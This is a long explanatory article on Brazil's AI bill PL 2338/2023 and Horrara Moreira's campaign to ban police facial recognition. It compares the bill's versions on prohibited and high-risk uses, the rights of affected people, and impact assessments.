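# Horrara Moreira on risk classification and rights in Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

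## Who is Horrara Moreira, and how did she take part in the Senate's work on the AI bill?

Horrara Moreira is a Brazilian lawyer and researcher. She has coordinated Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Take my face out of your sights"), a campaign for a total ban on facial recognition in policing. The campaign belongs to the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 digital-rights organisations and academic groups. The campaign and the coalition both took part in the debate over PL 2338/2023, a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) to regulate artificial intelligence in Brazil. Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the bill in May 2023. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress.

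Moreira's own part in the Senate's work is harder to document than the campaign's. She wrote the campaign's guide for legal professionals and argued its case in the press, but the papers that reached senators carry the names of organisations or of other people. Her views overlap a great deal with theirs, but it still matters who signed what, because the coalition wanted a good AI law overall, while the campaign focused on one technology.

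### The coalition and the campaign

Coalizão Direitos na Rede predates the AI debate, and its members had already worked on the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's internet-rights law, and the general data protection law (LGPD). The coalition dates its work on AI regulation to 2020 in *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a set of briefings for deputies. Its members include the consumer institute Idec and research centres such as LAPIN, a public-policy and internet laboratory whose staff did much of the writing on the AI bill.

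The coalition's members resolved to demand a ban and launched the campaign in June 2022, at Brazil's Internet Forum, according to an interview with Moreira in the news outlet Brasil de Fato (2023). Moreira explained that they had found no safe way to use the technology in Brazil. *Para quais rostos as câmeras apontam?*, a study of Brazilian resistance to facial recognition, compares the campaign with two others, #SaiDaMinhaCara and Sem Câmera na Minha Cara, and finds several strategies in common. Moreira was the campaign's coordinator in December 2023, but it is unclear whether she still is.

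### Moreira's case for a ban

Moreira (2022) set out the argument at greatest length in *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*. The guide grew out of a workshop with members of Rio de Janeiro's Public Defender's Office and other lawyers. She drafted it and developed it with the campaign and Escola de Ativismo, an activist training group, so it is both her text and the campaign's position. "Juristas" in the title means legal professionals in general, not the Senate's Commission of Jurists. The guide does not mention the AI bills then before Congress.

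Moreira begins by explaining how the police systems work. Cameras photograph everyone who passes, and software compares each face with a police database. When the similarity to a wanted person reaches a set level, the system alerts officers, who may stop the person in the street. She distinguishes this from the older practice of showing a victim an album of suspects, which has produced many wrongful convictions. She does not see the software as a cure for those convictions, because it also fails often and costs a great deal.

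Moreira reports that Bahia spent R$665 million on facial recognition in 2021, yet only 3.6% of the 903 alerts there in 2019 had led to arrest warrants, fewer than 34 people. At Rio's Maracanã stadium in 2019, police detained eleven people based on the software's matches, and seven of them had been misidentified. She also cites error rates of about 96% from Detroit's police chief and 81% from a University of Essex study in London.

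An alert that leads to no warrant is not necessarily a mistaken match, and eleven detentions are a small sample. Most alerts can also be wrong even when the software misreads few faces. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, ten of them wanted, and the software wrongly matches one innocent face in a thousand. It will raise about 100 false alarms and at most ten correct ones, so roughly nine alerts in ten will be wrong. This hardly weakens Moreira's point, because a false alarm harms the person the police stop, whatever its statistical cause, and searching crowds for a handful of people will tend to produce many false alarms.

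One of her five Brazilian cases involves a false match that led police in Piauí to arrest José Domingos Leitão, a 52-year-old bricklayer, in 2021. The identification institute of the Federal District's police had confused him with a credit-card fraudster. Police took him to the Federal District, and he spent three days in custody before they admitted the mistake. Moreira notes that all five cases involve Black, brown or other non-white people.

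Five cases chosen by a campaign cannot establish a rate. Research on racial disparity gives Moreira better support, though it is less direct than campaigners tend to suggest. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), writing for the coalition, cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 test, which found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ were more accurate on white men than on Black people and women. That test measured how well software classified a person's gender, which is a different task from matching a face against a list of suspects. In her interview with Brasil de Fato, Moreira says that research has also found disproportionate errors on trans people's faces.

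Besides objecting to facial recognition's errors, Moreira links the technology in the same interview to mass imprisonment and the disproportionate jailing of Black people. Brazil has the third-largest prison population in the world. Correct matches also send people into that system, so more accurate software would not answer this part of her objection.

In Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades*, Moreira was asked about a system with almost no errors and replied that it would still be inherently racist. Her explanation there is not her best, because she describes how biased training affects accuracy when the question already assumed an accurate system. She also suggests that a system given more data on Black people might indicate that they commit more crimes. That would be a fair worry about software that predicts crime, but a face matcher only compares images.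 Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais* (2022), the open letter behind the campaign, makes a stronger argument, that greater accuracy on Black, Indigenous or trans faces would make those groups easier to map and follow. It therefore calls for a ban and expressly rejects a mere moratorium.

The guide is less absolute on this point than the letter. In it, Moreira concludes that the technology "in its current state of development" is not worthwhile, which leaves open, at least as worded, that a later version might be. A few lines later, she calls a ban necessary to stop the automation of rights violations. By the 2023 interview, she had dropped the qualification about the technology's current state and was emphasizing Brazil's history of imprisonment.

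The LGPD classes facial data as sensitive, but leaves data processing for public security to a separate statute, which Congress had not passed. In the guide, Moreira asks who, without that statute, sets the criteria for treating someone as a suspect. A year later she told Brasil de Fato that no legislation authorised the state to use facial recognition at all, although every Brazilian state was using it. In another interview, with the Bahia edition of Brasil de Fato, she asked how closely a face must resemble a suspect's before a police stop becomes acceptable. She also warned that unmarked cameras can reveal where people have been and with whom, and that a government could use them against minorities or political opponents.

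Moreira's argument that a statute is missing is awkward for a campaigner who wants a ban, because Congress could answer it by passing one. An AI law that prohibited live facial recognition "except" for certain police purposes might supply the authorisation she says is lacking. The open letter's signatories anticipate this problem and hold that the dangers would remain even with a data protection law for policing in force.

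### From a law of principles to a law of risks

The AI bill began as a reaction to an earlier one, PL 21/2020, proposed by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck. The Chamber approved a revised version of that bill in September 2021 under an urgent procedure. Azevedo and colleagues describe the revised text as mostly a statement of principles. It required no impact assessment, and under its default liability rule, a person harmed by an AI system would have to prove that somebody was at fault. Yasmin Curzi, a law professor at Fundação Getulio Vargas, recalls in CIVICUS's *Brazilian Civil Society’s Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance* that industry favoured the earlier bill and civil society pushed hard against it.

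Pacheco responded in February 2022 by creating the Commission of Jurists, a group of 18 legal experts. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the lawyer Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report. After public hearings and a seminar with foreign specialists, the jurists published a draft law on 6 December 2022, and Pacheco introduced it as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. According to a later report by Senator Eduardo Gomes, the Senate created a temporary committee, the CTIA, on 15 August 2023 to examine this and the other AI bills. Gomes was the committee's rapporteur, responsible for writing the text that senators would vote on.

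PL 2338/2023 is a risk-based bill, which means it sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do and attaches heavier duties to the more dangerous ones. It prohibits uses of excessive risk, with exceptions for some of them, allows high-risk uses with extra duties, and applies basic rules to everything else. A law of principles sets only general aims, such as fairness and transparency. Under such a law, a company that screens job applicants with software must avoid discrimination but can decide for itself what that involves. A risk-based law can class recruitment software as high-risk and require the company to document the dangers and its measures against them, so that an inspector has something to check. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) told the jurists that without specific obligations, a new regulator would have nothing to enforce.

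The coalition described to the jurists two methods for deciding which uses of AI are high-risk. In the first, the law contains a fixed list of high-risk sectors and purposes, such as software that looks for patterns of disease in health care. In the second, a series of questions about each system determines its risk level. A list is predictable but can become outdated, while a procedure adapts to the case and leaves more room for argument. The coalition also asked for a ban on five uses (facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, autonomous weapons, emotion recognition and social scoring) and for the regulator to have the power to add others.

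Moreira's campaign was concerned almost entirely with which risk level facial recognition was assigned. The high-risk category rests on the assumption that safeguards can reduce a danger to a tolerable level. The campaign rejects that assumption for facial recognition in policing, so it would have seen even strict high-risk duties as a defeat.

### Five interventions and their authors

Between 2022 and 2024, the coalition and the campaign made five main interventions on AI legislation, two of them before PL 2338/2023 existed.

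- On 20 June 2022 the coalition's executive secretariat emailed the open letter for a ban to the Commission of Jurists. The text was already three months old, and the Senate's mail system marked the message as possible spam. More than 40 organisations and over 130 individuals had signed. Moreira is not on the list.
- On 30 June 2022 the coalition sent the jurists its full contribution, which it posted online on 6 July. Three people signed for it: Cynthia Picolo of LAPIN and André Fernandes of the Recife institute IP.rec, who led the coalition's AI working group, and Fabricio Solagna, its executive secretary. Besides the five prohibitions, they asked for human review of automated decisions and for impact assessments open to the public.
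- On 14 June 2023 the coalition published a letter of support for PL 2338/2023 in its own name.
- In August 2023 came a technical note on the bill. Picolo, under her full surname of Azevedo, wrote it with her LAPIN colleagues Gabriela Buarque and José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira, and Ladyane Souza and Maria Paula Russo Riva reviewed it for Me Representa, another member organisation. The authors praised the bill's mix of risk rules and rights but wanted more work on facial recognition, among other things. For wrongful arrests in Brazil they cite the campaign's website.
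- On 9 May 2024 Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and five other bodies wrote to Gomes about his preliminary substitute text, a full replacement for the bill's wording. The campaign signed in its own right, next to Rede de Justiça Criminal and the criminal-law institute IBCCRIM, the group Complexos, and EDHIA, a research group at the federal public defenders' school. Their main request was a ban on live facial recognition in public spaces without exceptions. No individual's name appears.

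The last of these is the most likely to contain Moreira's own work, since she had been speaking as the campaign's coordinator five months earlier. This is an inference from her job, and nothing in the document confirms it. Picolo's role is much easier to trace because she signed the open letter as an individual, signed the contribution to the jurists for the coalition, and co-wrote the technical note.

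### Did Moreira speak at a Senate hearing?

Horrara Moreira has no confirmed appearance in the Senate's work on the AI bill, but the evidence is too limited to say that she never spoke. She is not among the speakers announced for the committee's 13th meeting, on the afternoon of 31 October 2023, or for a Senate debate on 11 June 2024. But these were only two of many sessions. In a University of Brasília dissertation, Ana Luiza Gomes (2026) counts 14 public hearings of the temporary committee, with 89 outside guests, and the jurists had held their own hearings in 2022.

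Other people linked to the coalition did take part in the Senate's discussions. The speakers in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the transcript of the June debate, include Rafael Zanatta, director of Data Privacy Brasil, a member of the coalition. The Senado Federal's minutes of a human rights committee hearing on AI, held at Senator Paulo Paim's request, list Paula Guedes as the coalition's representative.

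## Which AI uses did the bill ban or call high-risk, and what did the campaign want changed?

Every version of the bill bans AI that manipulates people into harmful behaviour. Every version also bans social scoring, in which the state ranks citizens by their conduct to decide their access to services. But all versions let the police use live facial recognition in some circumstances, which is what the campaign most wanted to change. In the joint submission of 9 May 2024, the campaign and its co-signatories asked the rapporteur, Gomes, to delete all the exceptions that allow this, but the Senate kept them. The Senate did move closer to the signatories' position on autonomous weapons, and restored a list of high-risk uses that Gomes had removed.

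### Three versions of the rules

The Senate changed the articles on risk several times. The table compares the bill as Pacheco introduced it, in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (2023), with the preliminary substitute text that Gomes presented on 24 April 2024 and the text that senators passed in December.

| | May 2023 bill | April 2024 draft | December 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities the bans cover | Implementation and use | Implementation and use | Development, implementation and use |
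| Child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on systems that enable it | Ban on systems with that purpose |
| Predicting who will commit crimes | High risk | Banned | Banned, though a similar use is on the high-risk list |
| Autonomous weapons | No rule | Banned in three situations | Banned |
| Live biometric identification in public spaces | Police use in three cases, with a specific federal law and court authorisation | Banned, with four exceptions | Banned, with four exceptions |
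| High-risk uses | List of 14, which the regulator updates | Thirteen criteria for regulators to apply | Open list, which regulators update |

Some of the December bans apply only to systems whose purpose is to cause the harm. In an August 2025 paper for deputies, Coalizão Direitos na Rede objects that purpose is hard to prove. It argues that a tool that can generate child abuse images would be lawful as long as nobody created it for that. The April draft was stricter on this point. The condition matters less for crime prediction, because a company that sells software to score people's risk of offending would struggle to deny its purpose.

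### The exceptions for live facial recognition

In practice, the original text set harder conditions on facial recognition than the two later ones, which look stricter because they start from a prohibition. Under article 15 of Pacheco's original text, police could identify people remotely and continuously in public spaces only if a specific federal law provided for it and a court authorised it in connection with an individual prosecution. Even then, they could use it only for crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, for crimes in progress, or to find victims and missing people.

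Moreira complained at the time that no such law existed. On its face, the original bill would have halted live facial recognition by police until Congress passed one. A separate bill on facial recognition by public bodies, PL 1828/2023, reached the Senate from the Chamber only around the end of August 2026, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023).

Gomes's April draft dropped the requirement for a specific law and kept prior court authorisation for only one of its four exceptions. The December text has the same four, with small changes of wording:

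- gathering evidence for a criminal investigation or trial, if a court has authorised it, there are reasonable signs that the person took part, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not a minor one;
- searching for crime victims or missing people, or responding to a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or safety;
- catching people in the act of crimes that carry more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge;
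- recapturing defendants who have escaped, and carrying out arrest warrants and other restrictive court orders.

The main safeguard that the December text adds to the April draft is notice to a judge. An earlier change weakened another safeguard, the original bill's requirement that an official review the software's match before anyone acted against the person. The later texts still mention a review but no longer specify when it must happen, so police might argue that checking after the arrest is enough.

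The exception for arrest warrants probably matters most, because the police systems already compare the faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. A court that issues a warrant also authorises the arrest of one person, not the scanning of everyone else. Coalizão Direitos na Rede argues that the exceptions would legalise much of the current use.

The coalition also complains of a "normative limbo" because the December text does not give the excepted uses a risk level or governance rules. The original bill had put biometric identification on the high-risk list, so any use it allowed would have carried the extra duties. Shortly before the Senate vote, coalition member André Fernandes told Brasil de Fato that police facial recognition was still a gap in the text.

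### Would better accuracy answer the case for a ban?

Much of the public criticism of the cameras concerns mistakes. In the May 2024 submission, Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its co-signatories mention that police violently stopped a mother and son in Bahia, and that a football supporter's wrongful detention in Sergipe led the state to abandon its system. In its 2025 paper, the coalition adds that São Paulo's city system mistook an elderly man for a fugitive rapist that April.

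These cases, like Moreira's five, show that the harm recurs but not how often. More accurate software would reduce it, and so would officers checking each match carefully before stopping anyone. On its own, the argument that the software makes mistakes supports a strict accuracy standard or a moratorium at least as well as it supports a permanent ban.

The signatories also argue that the technology is poor value. They cite research by Panóptico, a project that monitors facial recognition, on what Bahia could have bought with the money, including 1,500 ambulances or 300 urgent-care units. The comparison illustrates the scale of the spending but does not measure whether the cameras reduced crime.

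Counting arrests made after alerts would not settle that either, because police might have caught some of those people anyway, and responding to alerts takes time from other work. A better test would compare crime before and after installation in districts that received cameras and in similar districts that did not. If crime had been following the same trend in both groups, the difference between their later changes would be a fair estimate of the cameras' effect. The signatories' submission contains no such comparison, and their case does not really depend on one.

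Their main argument is that the system scans everybody. If police are looking for one wanted person at a bus station that 50,000 people use each day, the software has to measure all 50,000 faces. Even if it were perfectly accurate and raised no false alarms, the other 49,999 people would still go through a police identity check without being suspected of anything. The submission describes this as inherently disproportionate and warns that it discourages people from speaking and assembling freely, whether or not their faces are in the database.

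The cameras can intrude more than an officer who watches the crowd with a photograph in hand, even if software deletes every non-matching face within seconds. An officer cannot watch every entrance all day, and the public cannot easily check that the faces are deleted. The police can also load a different list of faces into the same cameras overnight.

However, the scanning argument is stronger against some of the four exceptions than others. A court can authorise a search for one suspect at one place for a few days, and a search for a missing child can end when somebody finds the child. But catching crimes in progress and carrying out warrants both require cameras that run all the time, because nobody knows in advance when or where the person will appear. Even a senator who rejected a total ban would have had good reason to delete those two exceptions.

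The campaign's position is hardest to defend in the case of missing people. The signatories raise the same objection to all four exceptions and never weigh a few hours of scanning against the life of someone who has been kidnapped. They could reply that a city must install the whole camera network before it can use it for rare emergencies, and will then find other uses for it. They come close to this argument when they warn that the exceptions could greatly increase the number of people in biometric databases, but they do not make it explicitly.

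In May 2024 the signatories wanted to ban the use of live biometric identification in public spaces by anyone, including shops and stadium operators. By August 2025 the coalition's proposed wording was narrower on this point, covering only public security.

### Autonomous weapons, development and distribution

Gomes's April draft would have banned autonomous weapons only if they were outside meaningful human control, if their effects were unpredictable or indiscriminate, or if their use would violate international humanitarian law. It set conditions for the rest, including limits on when and where they could be used, constant supervision and a legal review beforehand.

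Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its co-signatories called these provisions surprisingly permissive. They argued that nobody should delegate decisions about life and death to machines, and that no other country had put such rules into a general AI law. They also said the draft contradicted itself by regulating weapons while excluding national defence from its scope, which they thought made it possible to use such weapons for public security within Brazil. Their proposed wording appears to ban autonomous weapons outright and delete the conditions, while their commentary asks for a separate law on them after a wider public debate.

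The December text unconditionally bans autonomous weapons, which it defines as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. But article 1 of the version from National Congress (2024) exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence. The ban would therefore apply to the police and private security companies, but largely not to the armed forces. That is still a substantial result for organisations concerned with policing.

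The signatories had less success in getting the bans extended to development and distribution. They argued that companies should not be allowed to build and sell systems in Brazil that were too dangerous to use there. The Senate added development but not distribution. The bill defines a distributor separately from a developer, as someone who makes a system available for others to use, so a firm that only resells a prohibited product may escape the ban.

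The ban on development may also be narrower than its wording suggests, because article 1 exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Read literally, this exemption would let a company build a prohibited system as long as it never released it. But the bill also requires developers to take measures against prohibited uses of their products. This duty could apply to a company whose ordinary face-matching software is used in an illegal camera network.

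### Why the campaign left biometrics off the high-risk list

The May 2023 bill listed 14 high-risk uses, including exam grading, recruitment and border control. Gomes's April draft replaced the list with criteria such as how many people a system would affect, how vulnerable they were and how hard the harm would be to reverse. A proposed network of regulators, the SIA, would later decide which systems met the criteria.

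The signatories asked for ten of the 14 uses to be restored. They left out biometric identification and three kinds of software for policing and investigations, explaining that biometrics and predictive policing already belonged in the excessive-risk category.

The choice fitted the campaign's view that safeguards could not make police facial recognition acceptable, but it was risky because the bans were narrower than the entries the signatories gave up. The original entry covered all biometric identification, including searches of recorded video, while the ban they wanted seems to have covered only live identification. A program that searches police databases for hidden links between people does not necessarily score anyone's risk of offending, so it too might have fallen outside the bans. Regulators could have added such uses later under the criteria, but the law would not have named them.

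The December text kept the ban on predictive policing, but in a confusing form. Article 13 prohibits systems that assess people's traits or past behaviour to estimate their risk of committing crimes. Article 14 permits profiling individuals to predict actual or potential offences, which it lists as high-risk. A police force could claim that the same program falls under either article. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants the use listed in Article 14 moved to the prohibited list. It cites research by the news organisation ProPublica on COMPAS, an American system, as evidence that such predictions reinforce racism.

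The coalition also wants a ban on emotion recognition, which it had requested from the Commission of Jurists in 2022 and which the Senate classed as high-risk. Here it objects to the method itself. People and cultures express feelings differently, so software cannot reliably read an emotion from facial features, however thoroughly it is documented.

### What the health condition would leave out

The signatories gave health care as an example of why they distrusted the April draft. The original bill counted all health applications as high-risk, including those that assist diagnosis. Under the draft, regulators would consider health applications only "when there is a risk to people's physical integrity".

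A program that reads scans for tumours would clearly meet this condition. Software that orders a waiting list for surgery is harder to classify, because a hospital could describe it as administration, but a patient who waits too long may die. For this reason, the submission argues that regulators cannot cleanly separate managing health services from providing care. It mentions an automated formula used in the United States to estimate kidney function, which treated Black patients differently and physically harmed them by leaving them at the end of the transplant queue for years.

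The condition would not cover some other harms. A leak of psychiatric records damages a person's privacy and perhaps their employment. A program that wrongly denies payment for treatment may ruin a family financially even if the patient recovers. The draft's general criteria also included effects on rights and on access to a service, so regulators could still have classed such systems as high-risk, but patients would have had to wait for them to do so.

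The condition did address a real problem, though, because the original wording has no threshold and would give a diagnostic system and an appointment-reminder app the same classification. A list naming diagnosis, treatment, triage and access to care would have dealt with this better than either version.

### A fixed list or criteria

If the law itself lists high-risk uses, an employer that screens applicants with software knows from the first day that it has high-risk duties, and rejected applicants know it too. Under the April draft, neither would have known until the SIA issued its rules, which would have given companies a reason to lobby for a delay. Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its co-signatories saw the change as an attempt to suspend obligations that business found costly, and complained that it would leave Brazilians with fewer guarantees than Europeans.

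Criteria are easier to adapt than a list, and they can also spare harmless products that fall within a listed field. The research institute ITS Rio examined 110 Brazilian AI initiatives and judged that 35% could be high-risk under the bill, compared with 18% in a similar European study of the EU's AI Act. The two samples may contain different kinds of systems, so the gap does not prove that the Brazilian rules were twice as broad, but 35% is still too large a share for the category to cover only rare dangers.

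The signatories wanted the law to list ten uses as a minimum and let the SIA add others under the criteria. They would also have let each sector's regulators define exceptions. This seems the best of the available designs, since it protects people immediately in the obvious cases and leaves the doubtful ones for later.

The Senate adopted much the same structure. In Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the minutes of the committee's vote on 5 December, Gomes defended an open list, arguing that a closed one would become static and give an unfair advantage to companies whose equally risky uses were not on it. In return, he accepted part of an amendment that requires regulators to justify any addition.

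The campaign had less success with the contents of the high-risk list. Credit scoring was in the original bill and was one of the ten uses that the signatories wanted back, but the December text omits it. That text also omits the recommendation systems of online platforms, which an intermediate draft had included. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants both restored, and points out that unfair credit scores can cut people off from other rights that depend on borrowing. Without that change, a bank's scoring software would be classed as high-risk only if regulators added it and could justify doing so.

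## What rights and impact assessments did the bill provide for people affected by AI?

The 2023 bill gave everyone affected by an AI system the right to information about it, an explanation of its decisions, a chance to contest them and human review. The Senate limited explanation, contestation and human review to high-risk systems. It kept the algorithmic impact assessment compulsory for those systems but made the preliminary assessment, which sorts systems by risk, optional. Police would have to assess the dangers of facial recognition cameras before using them, yet a person the software misidentified might have no right under the bill to an explanation.

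### Who holds the rights, and against whom

The approved text covers any person or group that an AI system affects, directly or indirectly, even if they are not customers or users, such as a passer-by whose face a camera scans. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) had asked for groups to be included, arguing that AI often affects whole communities, and the Senate later added them. People hold these rights against the system's developer, distributor and deployer (the organisation that uses it). They can enforce them individually or collectively, through the competent administrative body or in court.

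| Right | May 2023 bill | December 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Information that AI is involved | All systems, before use, with a description of the system, its operators and the types of personal data | All systems, but only about the person's interactions with AI; pure cybersecurity and cyberdefence systems are exempt |
| Explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction | All systems, within 15 days, extendable once | High-risk systems, within a "reasonable" time |
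| Contesting a result | Any system, if the result has relevant legal effects or a significant impact | High-risk systems |
| Review by a human | Same condition as contesting, unless demonstrably impossible | High-risk systems, depending on context, risk and the state of technology |
| Non-discrimination and correction of bias | All systems | All systems, for "unlawful or abusive" discrimination |
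| Privacy and data protection | All systems | All systems |

The right to an explanation also lost much of its content. Azevedo and colleagues give the example of an elderly person who wants to know why an algorithm refused them a loan. Under Pacheco's version, the bank would have had to disclose the system's logic, the data and their source, how much the software contributed to the decision and, where appropriate, the weight of each criterion. The approved text requires "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information, subject to trade secrets, and leaves the details to regulation. The applicant could not claim even that while credit scoring stayed off the high-risk list, and would have to rely on the LGPD, which lets people request a review of fully automated decisions.

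Pacheco's version also required a human to make the final decision if the effects would be hard to reverse or could endanger someone's life. The approved chapter on rights has no such rule. It keeps a general duty to have high-risk systems supervised by people who can understand them and intervene, but waives this duty if supervision is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as long as the organisation adopts effective alternatives.

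A change in the definition of indirect discrimination could decide court cases. Under the original bill, a neutral-looking criterion that disadvantaged a group counted as discrimination unless it had a reasonable and legitimate justification. Under the approved text, it counts only if it is abusive or unlawful, so complainants seem to have more to prove. Idec (2024) gives the example of the credit bureau Serasa Experian, which used the first three digits of people's postcodes in its scores. These digits had an 83% correlation with where non-white people lived. Gomes cut the original bill's separate section on discrimination from his April draft. Idec wanted it back, but the Senate did not restore it.

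### The preliminary assessment

The preliminary assessment is a simplified self-assessment that establishes a system's risk category. A firm that sells software for screening job applicants could complete it by finding recruitment on the high-risk list. The algorithmic impact assessment is much more thorough. It would require the firm to find out whether its software rejects women or Black applicants more often than others with similar qualifications, and how to correct this.

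Pacheco's bill required a preliminary assessment of every AI system before it went on the market or into service. Suppliers had to keep a record even if they concluded that the system was not high-risk, and faced penalties if a fraudulent or incomplete assessment had hidden a high risk. Under the approved text, companies "may" carry out this assessment but don't have to. Doing so counts as good practice, which can benefit the company if it later faces sanctions. Regulators can still demand an assessment or reclassify a system.

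In *Complementação de Voto*, the supplementary report he wrote shortly before the committee's vote, Gomes explains the change as a way to respect and encourage economic freedom. According to the Senado Federal's record of the plenary vote, senators adopted the substitute text, changing only the wording of article 44, so the step remained optional in the version sent to the Chamber.

A company cannot escape its high-risk duties by skipping the preliminary assessment. The original bill required an impact assessment only if the preliminary one had classed the system as high-risk, but the version the Senate approved requires it whenever the system or its use is in fact high-risk. Inspectors will still find it harder to catch a wrong classification if the company never recorded one. Public bodies must publish the preliminary assessments of their high-risk systems, but a body that never made any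 could argue that it has nothing to publish.

### The algorithmic impact assessment, step by step

The 2023 bill set out the process in some detail:

1. Once the preliminary assessment classes a system as high-risk, its supplier or operator must assess its impact and share both documents with the authority.
2. A professional or team with technical, scientific and legal knowledge, and with functional independence, does the work. The authority decides when the assessors must come from outside the company.
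3. The assessors record how the system works, its benefits, its known and foreseeable risks, and how likely and serious the harm is. They include the number of people it could reach and the results of tests, especially for discrimination.
4. They describe the measures that reduce the risks and justify whatever risk remains. If the harm could be irreversible, they must also consider incomplete or speculative evidence.
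5. The conclusions become public, apart from trade secrets. They cover the system's purpose, where and when it will operate, the remaining risk and any involvement of affected groups.
6. The assessment continues throughout the system's life, with regular updates at intervals that the authority sets. Each update includes a consultation of interested parties, which can be a simple one. If an unexpected risk appears, the company must immediately tell the authority and the people affected.

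Gomes then partly accepted ten amendments to remove requirements that were "excessive", according to the Senado Federal's record of the committee meeting. The approved article 25 puts the duty on the developer or deployer, depending on its role. Its shorter minimum list consists of the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures to reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. Regulators set the other requirements, within limits that include the system's life cycle.

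Public bodies lost some duties too. Under the original bill, a city that planned to use a high-risk system first had to hold a public consultation and hearing, at which it would disclose the data, the general logic and the test results. The approved version's list of public-sector duties omits this requirement but includes keeping a log of who used the system, in which case and for what purpose. Both versions require a public body to stop using a system if the impact assessment identifies risks that the body cannot eliminate or substantially reduce.

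### What the coalition asked for

In their August 2023 note, Azevedo and colleagues objected that the original right to information applied before a person "contracts or uses" a system. A person scanned by a street camera or scored for credit by a bank neither contracts nor uses the system. They proposed extending the right to anyone whose personal data a system processes. They also warned against organisations hiding important facts in more text than anyone can read, a practice they call "opacity through transparency".

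They demanded more of public bodies, each of which would have to publish the impact assessments of its high-risk systems on its website without waiting for a request, along with the supplier, the price, the organisations with access to the data, and the ways to contest a decision. Residents could then have seen what facial recognition their state had bought and which risks it had accepted.

By 2025 the Senate had narrowed the rights, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede was trying to widen them again in the Chamber of Deputies. In its paper on rights, the coalition calls the list of rights non-negotiable, arguing that databases of AI incidents show real harm to people. It accepts that rights should increase with risk, but wants human review and information about a system's capabilities and limitations to apply at every level of risk. It also wants people to be able to refuse the use of their data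 for training AI.

The coalition would also let people claim the high-risk rights against any system once they had demonstrated danger or actual harm. This would help the borrower whose bank uses unlisted software, but perhaps less than it appears, because someone who suspects discrimination often needs the explanation to demonstrate the harm. Requiring people to show a plausible risk instead would work better.

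### Black boxes, trade secrets and cost

The technical objection to a right to explanation is that deep-learning software finds patterns in enormous quantities of data through so many steps that even its developers may be unable to say why it produced a particular answer. Azevedo and colleagues accept that this is difficult, but report that many people see this "black box" as a convenient excuse for protecting trade secrets. They reply that an auditor can judge whether a system is lawful without tracing each result. For instance, the auditor can check whether the training data underrepresent Black people, or use automated accounts to test a music service's recommendations for gender bias.

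Audits of this kind reveal patterns, but they do not show why the software decided against a particular person. Face matching is easier to explain than the objection suggests. Nobody needs to understand how the network works to give a wrongly stopped man the photograph it matched him with, the similarity score, the score that triggers an alert and the name of the officer who checked the match.

The note proposes that the authority should be able to audit systems regardless of trade secrets and accredit outside researchers, bound by confidentiality, to see audit data. Its draft wording is more cautious than its commentary, allowing access to secrets only if this is strictly necessary and there is a well-founded suspicion of illegality. That seems a fair compromise, since a company could otherwise block the audit by declaring the relevant part secret.

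The 2025 paper also criticizes the clause that makes rights concerning high-risk systems depend on the state of technology. The coalition argues that a system is not fit for use if its makers cannot provide even a minimal explanation. It would also keep off the market any high-risk system that humans cannot supervise without disproportionate effort. This could exclude safety devices that must cut off an electricity line faster than a person can react. The rule would be workable if supervision meant being able to test the device and switch it off, rather than approving each action.

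The argument about cost is strongest against the compulsory preliminary assessment, because it also applied to harmless products. A small firm with a photo-sorting app would have had to document a risk that hardly anyone could take seriously. But a one-page form would have met most of this objection while still giving regulators a record to check. Gomes did, however, reject an amendment from Senator Mecias de Jesus that would have made rights subject to trade secrets, technical feasibility and "utility", among other criteria.

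### The supporter in Sergipe

The Sergipe football supporter from the May 2024 submission was escorted out of the stadium after a false match. If the approved text had been in force, he could have demanded that the state inform him about its use of AI, probably through a standard symbol at the gate. He could also have demanded that any unlawful bias be corrected, although he would have needed evidence that the software made more mistakes with people like him. His right to data protection would have been weak, because the LGPD leaves public security to a separate statute.

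It is doubtful that the supporter could have demanded an explanation or contested the match. These rights apply only to high-risk systems, and the approved text assigns no risk level to the police exceptions. A court might extend the rights to these exceptions, because it would be strange for people to have fewer rights when a use is lawful only by exception than they have with recruitment software. He could also have cited article 13, which requires due process and mentions a review of the match by the responsible official. He would not have needed the AI bill to seek compensation because, as Idec notes, the Constitution already makes public bodies liable for damage without proof of fault.

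The state's duties before the match are clearer. Article 23 requires an impact assessment before the use of biometric systems for identification, though a government lawyer might argue that this duty, like the article's others, applies only to high-risk systems. In the stadium's assessment, the state would have had to estimate how many innocent people the software would flag. With 15,000 spectators and one false match per 10,000 faces, the software would flag one or two at each game and about 45 over 30 games. The state would also have had to show whether errors fell more heavily on Black supporters, and how officers would check an alert before moving anyone. Azevedo and colleagues cite a Welsh police trial in which innocent people's faces triggered more than nine in ten of almost 2,500 alerts.

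Few Brazilian authorities seem to have assessed impacts without being required to. A 2024 survey of transparency in facial recognition projects found that around 80% of those surveyed had no impact reports. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary assessments, but it does not show that compulsory ones would fail. The approved text gives public bodies a "reasonable" period to make existing high-risk systems comply, so cameras already in use could keep operating in the meantime.

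### Why the campaign still wanted a ban

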